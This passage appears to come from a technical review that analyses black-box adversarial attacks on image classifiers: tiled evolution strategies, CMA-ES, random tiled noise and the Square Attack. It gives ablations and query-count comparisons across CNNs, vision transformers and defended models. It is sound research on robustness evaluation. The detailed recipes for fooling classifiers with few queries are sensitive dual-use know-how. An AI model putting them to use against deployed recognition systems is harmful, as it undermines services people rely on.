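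Huang and colleagues do not report a version that picks blocks at random, so it is unclear how much the Gaussian process contributes to their results. The flip version also keeps each useful switch immediately, whereas the parsimonious attack first measures a whole batch. That change alone could save many queries on images that need only a few switches.

The flip version also needs fewer queries than the parsimonious attack at nearby bounds. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, it averaged 203 queries to the parsimonious attack's 508 at a bound of 0.04, and 107 to 387 at 0.06. Its lead is narrower on a network with adversarial training and built-in denoising, where it succeeded on 79.2% of the images with a mean of 1,036 queries and the parsimonious attack succeeded on 73.4% with a mean of 1,529. Huang and colleagues also attacked Google's commercial image-recognition service with a limit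 of 500 queries. The flip version succeeded on eight of ten images with a mean of 155 queries, and the parsimonious attack succeeded on seven with a mean of 235.

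## Random tiled noise and evolution strategies

The parsimonious attack and CorrAttack test blocks one at a time. An evolution strategy randomly changes all variables at once and uses the outcome to choose the next random changes. Some of the best-known strategies become impractical with hundreds of thousands of variables. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) made them usable by searching over tile values instead of pixel values. The attack is score-based and uses the classifier's logits, the raw outputs from which its probabilities are computed. Meunier et al. also found that a single random tiled pattern, with no search, can often fool a classifier.

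### Two ways to stay within the bound

Evolution strategies usually let every variable take any real value, but the L-infinity bound keeps each tile's change between −ε and +ε. Meunier and colleagues tried two solutions.

In the continuous formulation, the attacker searches over an unrestricted number η for each tile and changes the tile by

ε tanh(η).

The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so no value of η can break the bound. Moon and colleagues argued that the best perturbations tend to lie at the corners of the box, where every value is ±ε. No finite η brings a tile exactly to ±ε, but η = 3 gives 99.5% of ε.

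In the discrete formulation, every tile sits at exactly +ε or −ε. The attacker searches over two real numbers a and b per tile, and sets the tile to +ε with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

This turns a choice between corners into a continuous search. It also adds noise, because the same a and b can produce different perturbations with different losses.

### The (1+1) strategy with Cauchy steps

The (1+1) evolution strategy keeps one candidate at a time. For each query, the attacker adds a random step to every variable and replaces the candidate with the result if the loss is at least as good. A common rule doubles the step size after a success and multiplies it by about 0.84 after a failure, so the step size stays roughly constant when one step in five succeeds.

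Meunier and colleagues drew the steps from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very large values far more often than a Gaussian does. Large steps help in the tanh formulation because the corners are far away. Suppose a tile has η = −2, which puts it at −0.96ε, but the attack would work better with the tile at +0.96ε. Moving it there takes a step of at least +4. With a step size of 1, a Gaussian produces such a step about three times in 100,000 draws, and a Cauchy distribution about eight times in 100.

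### CMA-ES and the cost of a covariance matrix

The other main strategy is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It samples a population of candidates and learns which combinations of changes tend to help. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes each generation as follows.

1. Draw λ candidates from a Gaussian distribution with mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C, which starts as the identity matrix.
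2. Rank the candidates by their loss. Move m to a weighted average of the better half, with the largest weights on the best candidates.
3. Update C so that steps similar to the successful ones become more likely.
4. Increase σ if successive moves of m point in similar directions, and reduce it if they cancel out.

In a search subspace with n variables, an attacker who learns only slopes has n values to learn, so the work grows in proportion to n. CMA-ES also has to learn how pairs of variables interact. Its matrix C has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, so that work grows with n².

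Hansen gives the learning rate for C as roughly μ/n², where μ is the effective number of selected candidates, usually about λ/4. New information therefore takes n²/μ generations, or about 4n² queries, to make up 63% of C. The table applies this estimate and his default population size to grids with three colour channels. The last column uses his estimate of the computing time on a 2.5 GHz Pentium 4, excluding query time.

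| Grid | Variables n | Entries in C | Population λ | Queries to learn C | Computing time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 tiles | 300 | 45,150 | 21 | 360,000 | 0.003 seconds |
| 30 × 30 tiles | 2,700 | 3.6 million | 27 | 29 million | 0.2 seconds |
| 50 × 50 tiles | 7,500 | 28 million | 30 | 225 million | 1.7 seconds |
| 299 × 299 pixels | 268,203 | 36 billion | 41 | 288 billion | 36 minutes |

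Modern computers are much faster, but the ratio between the rows stays the same. In double precision, the full covariance matrix would also take up about 575 gigabytes for raw pixels, compared with 0.45 gigabytes for 50 × 50 tiles, so tiling makes full CMA-ES possible.

However, they do not make C learnable within a normal query budget. With 7,500 variables, 10,000 queries allow about 333 generations, and less than 0.01% of the weight in C would then come from new information. Hansen mentions an exception for functions dominated by a single direction, where CMA-ES can learn a nearly optimal matrix in a number of queries proportional to n, but n is already 7,500 here.

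Diagonal CMA-ES, which Meunier and colleagues also tested, learns only one variance per variable. It can find that one tile needs larger steps than another, but not that two neighbouring tiles should change together. It can learn faster because it has fewer numbers to learn. *Fast Moving Natural Evolution Strategy for High-Dimensional Problems* (2022) uses a similar restriction, a diagonal part plus one extra direction, and raises one of the learning rates by a factor of (n − 5)/6. For 7,500 variables, this factor is about 1,250, but the corresponding time horizon is still about 22,500 generations.

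On a grid of this size, full and diagonal CMA-ES should behave almost identically in a short attack. Both would mostly average the better random patterns and move in that direction, much like NES, but using ranks instead of loss differences. The diagonal version has more chance to adapt its covariance on a much coarser grid or in a long targeted attack.

Tiling supplies part of the covariance structure that CMA-ES would otherwise have to learn. Gaussian noise sampled on a grid of tiles is also Gaussian over pixels, with a covariance matrix in which all pixels in the same tile are perfectly correlated. The attacker chooses this matrix in advance, without using any queries.

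### Query counts

In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a cap of 10,000 queries, the best version succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a mean of 630 queries. In targeted attacks with a cap of 100,000, Meunier and colleagues reached 100% with a mean of 6,662. They report improvements of 90 and 800 queries over the previous best, which roughly match the differences from the parsimonious attack's means of 722 and 7,485.

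The savings are therefore 13% and 11%. An evolution strategy on a fixed grid does about as well as a greedy search on a grid that becomes finer, so neither greedy search nor refining the grid seems essential for good results at this bound. The small differences could also come from tuning or the choice of images.

These results do not show how much tiling reduces the number of queries. The closest to an ablation is a CIFAR-10 setting with 32 tiles. If that means 32 tiles per side of the 32-pixel-wide image, every tile is one pixel. But a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, fewer than a 50 × 50 grid has on Inception-v3, so this setting is weak evidence of what tiling does for large images.

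### One random pattern without any search

The one-shot experiment gives more direct evidence about tiles. Meunier and colleagues divided each ImageNet image into equal tiles, added +ε or −ε to each tile with equal probability, and submitted the result to the classifier once. They counted how often the classifier got the image wrong, and repeated the test with different numbers of tiles, several values of ε and three networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16 with batch normalisation.

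Random noise without spatial structure is a very weak attack. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) cites a proof that, for linear classifiers, the random noise needed to change the predicted class is longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor that grows with √d, which is 518 for Inception-v3. Trained networks are similarly tolerant. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image that had a known adversarial perturbation. The random perturbations mostly failed, even at up to five times the length of the adversarial one.

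A single random pattern succeeds far more often when its tiles are a suitable size. Meunier and colleagues plot success rate against the number of tiles, and the curves peak at the same number for all three networks, regardless of ε. Inception-v3 is the most resistant of the three.

This experiment measures how sensitive the classifier is to patterns of a given scale. The attacker makes only one attempt, without estimating a gradient or comparing losses, so an easier search cannot explain why some tile sizes work better than others. Apart from clipping at black and white, every pattern changes every pixel value by exactly ε, so its L2 norm is the same for any tile size. This rules out larger steps and localised changes as explanations too.

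### Why tile size changes the success rate

For a linear loss, we can calculate the effect of tile size. Take tiles s pixels wide, and let Gₜ be the sum of the gradient entries in tile t. A random pattern changes the loss by the sum of ±εGₜ over all tiles. This is zero on average, with a typical size of

ε √(Σ Gₜ²) = ε s √α |g|,

where α is the captured share. For single pixels, the typical size is ε|g|. Tiling therefore multiplies the effect of random noise by s√α, which is the square root of the predicted query saving αd/m.

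If six-pixel tiles capture 25% of the gradient's squared length, as in the earlier illustration, the factor is 3, which can greatly raise the success rate. At ε = 0.05, the noise on an Inception-v3 input has an L2 length of about 26. Suppose the shortest adversarial perturbation is 0.4 long, roughly what Chen and colleagues' results imply for a white-box attack on this network. To succeed, pixel noise must then raise the loss by 8 times its typical amount, which practically never happens. Tiled noise must raise it by only 2.7 times its typical amount, which happens for about one pattern in 270. At ε = 0.1, tiled noise would succeed about 9% of the time and pixel noise about three times in 100,000.

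These figures describe an image with an average margin. Images the classifier barely gets right need a smaller rise, so the rate over a set of images can be much higher. The noise is also so large that a linear model of the loss is only a rough approximation.

The best tile size maximises s√α. If the gradient's power fell steadily with frequency, s√α would keep increasing with tile size, and the best pattern would be a single uniform shift in each colour channel. A peak at a finer grid means that the classifier is more sensitive to patterns of intermediate scale than to the smoothest ones. Guo and colleagues' random cosine noise, which had no tile borders, also worked best with an intermediate cutoff, so this effect does not require sharp edges, although they may add to it.

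Other kinds of patterned noise also work without gradients. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) uses Perlin and Gabor noise, which computer graphics programs use to imitate natural textures. A few parameters control how each pattern looks. The paper relates the parameters of Gabor noise to the share of images on which one pattern can fool the classifier, using random parameters and a limit of 16 brightness levels.

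### The same best scale for different networks

A shared peak suggests that the preferred scale does not depend on the details of one architecture. It could come from the photographs, the training common to all three networks, or convolution in general.

Inception-v3 normally takes images 299 pixels wide, and the other two networks take 224. With 28 tiles per side, for example, a tile is about 11 pixels wide on Inception-v3 and 8 on the others, but covers the same part of the photograph. If the best number of tiles is the same for all three networks, then tile size matters relative to the objects in the image, not to the width of the filters in pixels. However, the two input widths differ by only a third, and a broad peak could hide a difference of that size.

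Meunier and colleagues suggest that Inception-v3 resists tiled noise because its blocks combine filters of several sizes, some of which may be less sensitive to a given tile size. But plain NES, which doesn't use tiles, also failed about twice as often on Inception-v3 as on ResNet-50 or VGG16 in the bandit paper's L-infinity experiments. A larger margin on typical images would explain both results without involving filter sizes.

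### From one pattern to many

An attacker can repeat the one-shot attack with fresh patterns until one works. Meunier and colleagues tested this kind of tiled sampling, in which the classifier's earlier replies don't affect later patterns, and it succeeded on about 38% of the images. In the comparable untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, their best evolution strategy succeeded on 99.2%. The classifier's sensitivity to tiles is therefore enough by itself to make the attack work on a substantial minority of the images, but the others require an attacker who learns from the replies.

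The 38% is also an upper limit on the one-shot success rate for the same network, bound and type of pattern, because repeated sampling includes the first attempt. It also implies that images differ greatly in how easily they are misclassified, with some needing only a few patterns and others still classified correctly after thousands. If every image had the same chance of being misclassified under each pattern, a success rate of 38% after 10,000 patterns would correspond to a chance of 1 in 21,000 per pattern, and one-shot attacks would almost never work.

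These easy images affect the query counts of any attack that starts from random tiles at full strength. In the discrete formulation, if a and b start equal on average, the first generation of CMA-ES consists entirely of one-shot attacks. A success at this stage lowers the mean and median query counts, even though the strategy has not yet adapted. The same may be true of SignHunter's successes within 20 queries. The Square Attack also starts with a random pattern at the full bound, but uses vertical stripes instead of tiles.

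## Stripes and squares in the Square Attack

After starting with a striped perturbation, the Square Attack changes one square of it at a time. These squares can be anywhere in the image, whereas the parsimonious attack and CorrAttack use square blocks on a fixed grid. Andriushchenko and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for choosing squares, and they also tested the attack with other shapes, sign patterns and starts.

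### The L-infinity version

The attack is a random search on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the classifier gets the image wrong.

1. For each column of pixels and each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random. Add these one-pixel-wide vertical stripes to the image and query the result.
2. Look up the current side length h in a fixed schedule, and pick a random position for an h × h square inside the image.
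3. In each colour channel, choose a sign at random and add 2ε or −2ε to every value in the square.
4. Clip the image to the perturbation bound and to the valid range of brightness.
5. Query the new image. Keep the change if the margin falls, and discard it otherwise. Return to step 2 unless the margin is negative.

Adding 2ε to a perturbation value and then clipping sets it to +ε, whatever its sign was. Each square therefore replaces the pattern underneath it with one of eight uniform colours. Every submitted perturbation uses the full bound, except at pixels close to black or white.

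The first squares cover 5% of the image, and the schedule halves this share eight times. For a cap of 10,000 queries and an image 224 pixels wide, the squares have the following side lengths.

| Queries | Share of the image | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 to 50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
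| 4,000 to 6,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

On ResNet-50 with a bound of 0.05, the median attack takes 11 queries, which is enough for the stripes and about ten squares with sides of 50 pixels. Ten such squares cover at most half of the image, so at least half of a typical successful perturbation consists of stripes. The mean of 73 queries falls in the 25-pixel stage, and only attacks on the hardest images reach the small squares.

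The initial size is the attack's only tuned setting, and it matters little. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the initial share from 1.25% to 40% of the image, which corresponds to sides of 25 to 142 pixels. On ResNet-50 the mean stayed below 140 queries and the median below 20. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, repeated the attack and obtained similar means of 217, 78 and 31 queries on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16. Shrinking the squares much earlier raised the first two means to 272 and 92, while a smaller change to the schedule made hardly any difference. (The schedule that Wang calls the original has an extra halving after 500 queries.)

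Free placement also means that the squares barely restrict the search subspace. A 50-pixel square has 175 × 175 = 30,625 possible positions in a 224 × 224-pixel channel. The resulting patterns are linearly independent and span 61% of the channel's dimensions, so the lower dimension alone could reduce the number of queries by at most a factor of 1.6. The squares still favour low frequencies, because a square has the same spectrum as a tile of the same width.

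### The L2 version

Under an L2 bound, the attacker randomly picks two windows of equal size, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed L2 norm in the other. In that second window, the attacker blends the existing perturbation with a new pattern whose two halves have opposite signs. Each half has a sharp peak. In a large window, the magnitude before rescaling is about 1.6 at the peak, 0.6 one pixel away and 0.4 two pixels away. The whole perturbation always has an L2 norm of exactly ε before clipping to the valid brightness range.

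The first windows cover 10% of the image, and the attack starts from a 5 × 5 grid of the same patterns. On ResNet-50 with an L2 bound of 5, it uses a mean of 616 queries and a median of 170. Giving every pixel in a pattern its own random sign raises the mean to 1,050 and the median to 324, so shared signs also help under L2. A pattern with one peak does almost as well as the pattern with two, with a mean of 650 and a median of 171. Across ten runs of the standard attack with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 12 for the mean and 8 for the median.

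### Do squares suit convolution filters?

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter. A change to the image has the most room to act where it covers a whole filter. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square fully covers the largest number of filter positions. With filters s pixels wide, a rectangle of a × b pixels covers

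(a − s + 1)(b − s + 1)

positions. ResNet-50 begins with filters seven pixels wide. A 50 × 50 square covers 1,936 positions, and a 25 × 100 rectangle covers 1,786, only 8% fewer. The same number of pixels scattered at random over the image would cover practically none. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer compact shapes to scattered pixels, but a weak one for preferring squares to other compact shapes.

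In the ablation, replacing squares with rectangles raised the mean from 73 to 93 queries. But the rectangles also differed in size, so the extra 20 queries could come from the sizes as well as the shapes. Each rectangle's width and height were the square's side multiplied by independent random numbers from an exponential distribution. This keeps the average area the same, but half of the rectangles have less than about 40% of the square's area, and two thirds are more than twice as long in one direction as in the other.

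Filter coverage also does not explain why a square should have a uniform colour. A change that covers a filter with weights w can alter the output by up to ε Σ|w|, which it does when its signs match those of the weights. A uniform change alters the output by ε |Σw|. Many filters detect edges and have weights that sum to about zero, so they respond to a uniform square only along its border. A square of mixed signs would be a better choice for these filters.

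The attack also succeeded every time on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels and so cover a wider area. The mean number of queries ranged from 48 to 86 across the networks. This is only a mild test, since squares with sides of 25 to 50 pixels are large enough to cover many dilated filters too.

### Uniform squares and smooth gradients

The case for uniform colour depends on the smoothness prior. Suppose the gradient equals 1 at every pixel of a 50 × 50 square in one channel. Changing every pixel by one unit in the same direction then alters the loss by 2,500. If each pixel's change has a random sign instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the average size of the change in loss is about 40. Andriushchenko and colleagues generalise this to gradients made of blocks with a constant sign. For uniform squares, the expected size of the change is proportional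 to the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. With random signs, it is at most a constant multiple of the gradient's Euclidean length.

Their calculation assumes that each square lands exactly on one of the gradient's blocks. In the example, it would give uniform squares a 63-fold advantage, but in the ablation uniform squares reduced the mean number of queries only from 153 to 73, a factor of 2.1. Real gradients are evidently far from constant over 50 pixels. As with random tiles, uniform colour multiplies the typical change in a linear loss by h√α, where α is the share of the gradient's squared length captured by tiles h pixels wide. If queries fell in proportion, a factor of 2.1 would require 50-pixel tiles to capture 0.18% of the squared length, compared with 0.04% by chance.

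Some gradients are invisible to uniform squares. Take a checkerboard gradient, with the value

(−1)^(k+l)

in row k and column l. A square with an even side contains as many +1s as −1s, so its inner product with the checkerboard is exactly zero. A square with an odd side has one pixel left over, which for a side of 35 is one in 1,225. The paper prints the exponent as kl instead of k + l. With that formula, every 2 × 2 square would contain three +1s and one −1, and the inner product would not be zero.

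Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search on a smooth loss, with no bound on the perturbation, reaches points with arbitrarily small gradients, at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. The proof requires the random changes to have a reasonably large expected inner product with every possible gradient. Squares with independent signs meet this condition, but uniform squares fail it for checkerboard gradients, which alternate from pixel to pixel. Uniform squares still need only about half as many queries on these networks, because they sacrifice the ability to follow checkerboard gradients.

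### Locality and shared signs

The ablation used 1,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 and a bound of 0.05. Four of its runs vary whether the changed pixels form a square or are scattered over the image, and whether they share one sign per colour channel or have independent signs. The table gives the mean number of queries, with the median in brackets.

| Changed pixels | Independent signs | One sign per channel |
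|---|---|---|
| scattered | 401 (48) | 339 (53) |
| square | 153 (15) | 73 (11) |

All four versions start from vertical stripes, follow the same schedule for the number of pixels, and write values of +ε or −ε, so larger steps cannot explain the differences between them.

Switching from scattered pixels with independent signs to uniform squares reduces the mean number of queries by a factor of 5.5. Forming a square first reduces the mean by a factor of 2.6, and sharing the sign then reduces it by a further factor of 2.1. In the opposite order, sharing the sign reduces it by a factor of only 1.2, and forming a square then reduces it by a factor of 4.6. The share of the reduction due to locality therefore depends on the order of the changes. On a logarithmic scale, it is 57% when the square comes first and 90% when the shared sign does.

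Counting saved queries instead of factors narrows the range. Of the 328 queries saved, shared signs account for 80 with squares or 62 with scattered pixels, which leaves 76% or 81% for locality. The shares therefore depend on the choice of scale as much as on the order, and no single percentage describes the contribution of locality or of shared signs.

Some interaction was inevitable because pixels that share a sign form a smooth pattern only if they are next to each other. When 5% of the pixels are scattered at random and all change by the same amount, only 5% of the pattern's squared length is a uniform shift in colour, and the rest is noise spread over all spatial frequencies. We can learn little from this run about smooth patterns that cover the whole image.

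Squares beat scattered pixels by a factor of 2.6 even with independent signs, when the new pattern isn't smooth. For a linear loss, the typical effect of random signs depends only on the squared gradient entries of the changed pixels. On average, their total is the same for a square as for scattered pixels, so something else must favour the square. Huang and colleagues found that changing a block mainly alters the effects of nearby blocks. Scattered changes would then disturb every part of the image, including parts where the perturbation already works well, while a square would mainly disturb the area around it.

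The striped start could also contribute. A square erases a whole patch of stripes, which can have a consistent effect on a smooth gradient even if the new signs are random. Starting from noise and using squares with independent signs would test this, but the ablation doesn't include that run.

Wang found further evidence for locality by changing several squares per query. With 16 squares, the mean number of queries rose from 78 to 194 on ResNet-50 and from 217 to 431 on Inception-v3. For a linear loss, changing more squares should speed up the early steps, since the typical effect of 16 independent squares is four times that of one. But the attacker has to keep or discard all 16 together, and as the perturbation improves, a large random change is increasingly likely to make it worse.

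Unlike neighbouring pixels, colour channels work better when their signs can differ. When all three channels of a square share one sign, so that the square is always lighter or darker, the mean number of queries rises from 73 to 129. The attacker then has two colours to choose from instead of eight, and cannot correct one channel without affecting the others.

### What the stripes contribute

The next table compares four starts for the standard attack with uniform squares.

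| Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| independent random signs for every value | 91 | 26 |
| randomly placed squares | 90 | 20 |
| horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Vertical stripes reduce the mean query count by 18 and the median by 15 compared with unstructured noise. The similar reductions suggest that stripes save most attacks around 15 queries at the start but do little to speed up the rest of the search. The search is much slower with scattered pixels and independent signs. In that setting, stripes reduce the median from 132 to 48 queries but leave the mean at about 400, helping on the easier images but not the hard ones.

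The Square Attack's initial vertical stripes are smoother than unstructured noise, but they are not a low-frequency pattern. Each stripe is constant along its length, so the pattern's vertical frequency is zero. Horizontally, each column has an independent sign, so the pattern's power is on average equal at every frequency from 0 to 0.5 cycles per pixel, and half of it is above 0.25. Keeping only the lowest-frequency eighth of the cosine waves in each direction retains 12.5% of the stripes' power, compared with 1.6% for unstructured noise.

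The stripes come from a very small search subspace. A 224×224 image has 224 columns and three channels, so the attacker chooses 672 signs instead of 150,528. The formula for random tiled noise gives stripes √(224α) times the typical effect of unstructured noise on a linear loss, where α is here the share of the gradient's squared length that is constant down each column. Stripes have no advantage at an α of 0.45%, but at 4% they would be three times as effective as noise. A network could therefore be sensitive to stripes even if their subspace contains only a small part of its gradient.

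Andriushchenko and colleagues say they use stripes because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them, and cite work on high-frequency perturbations. The ablation is partly consistent with this, because randomly placed squares are much smoother than stripes but work less well as a starting point. However, it doesn't include wider stripes, which would show whether stripes help because they alternate rapidly or only because they are constant in one direction.

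The direction of the stripes also matters, with vertical stripes needing 10 fewer queries on average than horizontal ones, although their spectra differ only by a 90-degree rotation. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because over ten seeds the standard attack's mean query count had a standard deviation of 2 and its median a standard deviation of 1. Photographs look different when turned on their side, so networks could have learned to respond differently to vertical and horizontal patterns.

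Under an L2 bound, starting from stripes has almost no advantage over starting from random signs of equal magnitude. The attack averages 655 queries with stripes, 660 with random signs and 616 with its usual grid of peaked patterns. One reason could be that the stripes change each value by only 0.013, about a quarter of the L-infinity bound of 0.05. The L2 attack also shifts the perturbation's norm from window to window, which gradually removes the initial pattern.

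### Comparison with other attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the Square Attack with earlier attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a cap of 10,000 queries. The L-infinity bound was 0.05 and the L2 bound was 5. Each cell gives the results for Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16 with batch normalisation, in that order. The numbers for the parsimonious attack and the evolution strategies come from the original papers.

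| Bound | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | bandit, with tiles | 3.4%, 1.4%, 2.0% | 957, 727, 394 | 218, 136, 36 |
| L-infinity | parsimonious | 1.5%, –, – | 722, –, – | 237, –, – |
| L-infinity | full CMA-ES on tiles, continuous | 0.8%, 0.0%, 0.1% | 630, 270, 219 | 259, 143, 107 |
| L-infinity | diagonal CMA-ES on tiles, discrete | 2.3%, 1.2%, 0.5% | 424, 417, 211 | 20, 20, 2 |
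| L-infinity | SignHunter | 1.0%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 471, 129, 95 | 95, 39, 43 |
| L-infinity | Square Attack | 0.3%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 197, 73, 31 | 24, 11, 1 |
| L2 | bandit, with tiles | 9.8%, 6.8%, 10.2% | 1,486, 939, 511 | 660, 392, 196 |
| L2 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5%, 12.7%, 7.9% | 651, 582, 452 | 564, 467, 360 |
| L2 | Square Attack | 7.1%, 0.7%, 0.8% | 1,100, 616, 377 | 385, 170, 109 |

A median of 1 query on VGG16 means that the random stripes alone fool the network on at least half of the images. The discrete evolution strategy, which starts from random tiles at the full bound, also has very low medians, and its median on Inception-v3 is below the Square Attack's. But its means are two to seven times higher than the Square Attack's. The Square Attack's clearest advantage is therefore on the harder images, since a strong random pattern is enough for the easy half.

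The low query counts also depend on a loose limit on how much each pixel can change. With a limit of 4 brightness levels out of 255, about a third of the usual one, the mean on ResNet-50 rises from 73 to 652 queries and the median from 11 to 213. On Inception-v3, the failure rate reaches 5.4%.

Under L2, SimBA-DCT averages fewer queries than the Square Attack on two of the networks, but only because it fails on the harder images. On images that the bandit attack, SimBA-DCT and the Square Attack all solved, the Square Attack averaged 352, 287 and 217 queries, compared with 647, 563 and 421 for SimBA-DCT. With SimBA's usual step size of 0.2, the perturbation reaches a length of 5 after 625 accepted steps, and further queries don't help.

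For targeted L-infinity attacks on Inception-v3, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy. With the margin loss, the strongest competing class kept changing, and they suspect that successive updates cancelled each other. With cross-entropy, the attack succeeded on every image, using a mean of 4,584 queries and a median of 2,859, compared with 6,662 and 4,692 for full CMA-ES. The first squares covered 1% of the image, and their sides had shrunk from 30 to 11 pixels by the median query count. Under L2, the targeted Square Attack failed on 33.5% of the images, compared with 24.5% for the bandit attack and 25.5% for SimBA-DCT.

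### A test for misleading gradients

The Square Attack is also the only attack in AutoAttack, a standard suite for testing defences, that doesn't use gradients. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking. The Square Attack can still find these examples because it is a random search that only compares scores.

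Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit network, adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations, under an L2 bound of 2.5. White-box PGD with 100 random restarts left 36.0% of the images correctly classified, while a single run of the Square Attack left 2.4%. On ImageNet, a defence that averages a network's outputs over random perturbations kept 76.1% accuracy under PGD but only 0.4% under the Square Attack.

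AutoAttack uses much larger squares than the original Square Attack. According to *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021), AutoAttack's first squares cover 80% of the image. It stops after 5,000 queries but shrinks the squares on a schedule meant for 10,000. On a 224-pixel image, their sides would fall from 200 to 25 pixels, and the attack would end before the schedule's finer stages.

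Researchers also use the attack to test vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. *CLIPure* (2025) presents two variants of a defence for CLIP-based classifiers. Under the Square Attack with a bound of 8 brightness levels, one variant kept 3.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10%. The paper therefore uses the other variant for its main black-box evaluation.

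### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them through attention. The common model ViT-B/16 uses non-overlapping patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) attacked this model and Inception-v3 in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, using 1,000 images for each model and an L-infinity bound of 0.05. Their own attack is called RIBA.

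| Network | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| Inception-v3 | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception-v3 | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| ViT-B/16 | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16 | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Krone and colleagues conclude that the striped start works poorly on transformers. The Square Attack's median is three times as high on ViT-B/16 as on Inception-v3, while RIBA's rises only slightly and SimBA's falls. A weaker start would produce these results, because it mainly affects the easy images. However, they didn't run the Square Attack with another start, and strong random patterns of any kind may fool the transformer on fewer images.

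The mean number of queries is slightly lower on the transformer, which counts against the filter argument for squares. A convolution filter is applied at every position, but the transformer's patches are fixed, so a square can overlap several patches without fully covering any of them. By the 200th query the squares are 25 pixels wide, and only about 39% of them fully cover a patch. At 18 pixels the share drops to 3.5%. If squares worked mainly by covering whole filters, the later stages of the attack should be much less effective on ViT-B/16, but its hard images don't take more queries on average.

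In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of networks on 5,000 images, with a tighter bound of 4 brightness levels. Most of the networks had defences against adversarial examples. The table shows the percentage of images each network got wrong after 1,000 iterations, including those it already got wrong without an attack. XCiT is a transformer, ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and the ViT-B here uses small convolutions to prepare its patches.

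| Network | Parsimonious | Square Attack | SignHunter | Superpixel Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 72.0% | 84.6% | 80.8% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-50, robust (Salman) | 47.0% | 46.7% | 44.1% | 50.2% |
| XCiT-S12, robust | 37.4% | 36.5% | 33.7% | 39.7% |
| ViT-B, robust | 31.0% | 30.4% | 28.8% | 32.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, robust | 30.8% | 30.1% | 28.6% | 32.4% |

The Square Attack does much better than the parsimonious attack on the standard ResNet-50 but slightly worse on the four robust networks. The robust networks include both convolutional networks and transformers, so the kind of training seems to matter more than the architecture. The differences between the attacks are also larger than they look, because the networks make many of the errors without any attack. In Yatsura and colleagues' sample, for example, a robust ResNet-18 misclassified 47.5% of the unmodified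 images.

The Superpixel Attack replaces squares with patches of similarly coloured neighbouring pixels, so their borders tend to follow edges in the photograph. Oe and colleagues tested the effect of shape by running the same search with many divisions of the image, from square tiles to scattered groups of similarly coloured pixels. The most successful regions were compact and uniform in colour. The benefit of compactness supports using squares, but the benefit of following colours shows that squares are not the best shape in general. Across 19 networks, the new attack raised the success rate by an average of 2.1 percentage points over the best earlier attack. The gain also reflects a different search, which starts with a uniform change and divides the image into ever smaller regions.

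### Learning what to try next

The Square Attack draws positions and colours uniformly and shrinks its squares on a fixed schedule, whatever the classifier returns. Yatsura and colleagues instead trained two small neural networks to choose the size and colour of each square. Both networks receive the number of queries so far and the success rate of recent proposals, which the colour network receives separately for each colour. They trained both networks on a single CIFAR-10 classifier with white-box access, then used them unchanged in black-box attacks on other classifiers. Positions remained uniformly random, and the attack still began with stripes.

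The benefit is greatest when queries are scarce. With a cap of 500 queries, the learned version lowered accuracy on 16 robust CIFAR-10 networks by an average of 4.3 percentage points more than the better of the original and AutoAttack schedules. With a cap of 5,000, the difference was only 0.4 points. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with a cap of 500, the share of images still correctly classified fell from 8.8% to 2.9%.

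Part of this gain probably comes from a weakness in the original schedule, which is scaled to the query limit. With 500 queries instead of 10,000, the squares shrink 20 times as fast, so on a 224-pixel image they are only 9 pixels wide after 100 queries. The learned schedule shrinks them more slowly as long as many proposals succeed. In an ablation on another robust CIFAR-10 network, almost all of the improvement at 500 queries came from learning the sizes, which lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 76.9%. Learning the colours didn't lower it further.

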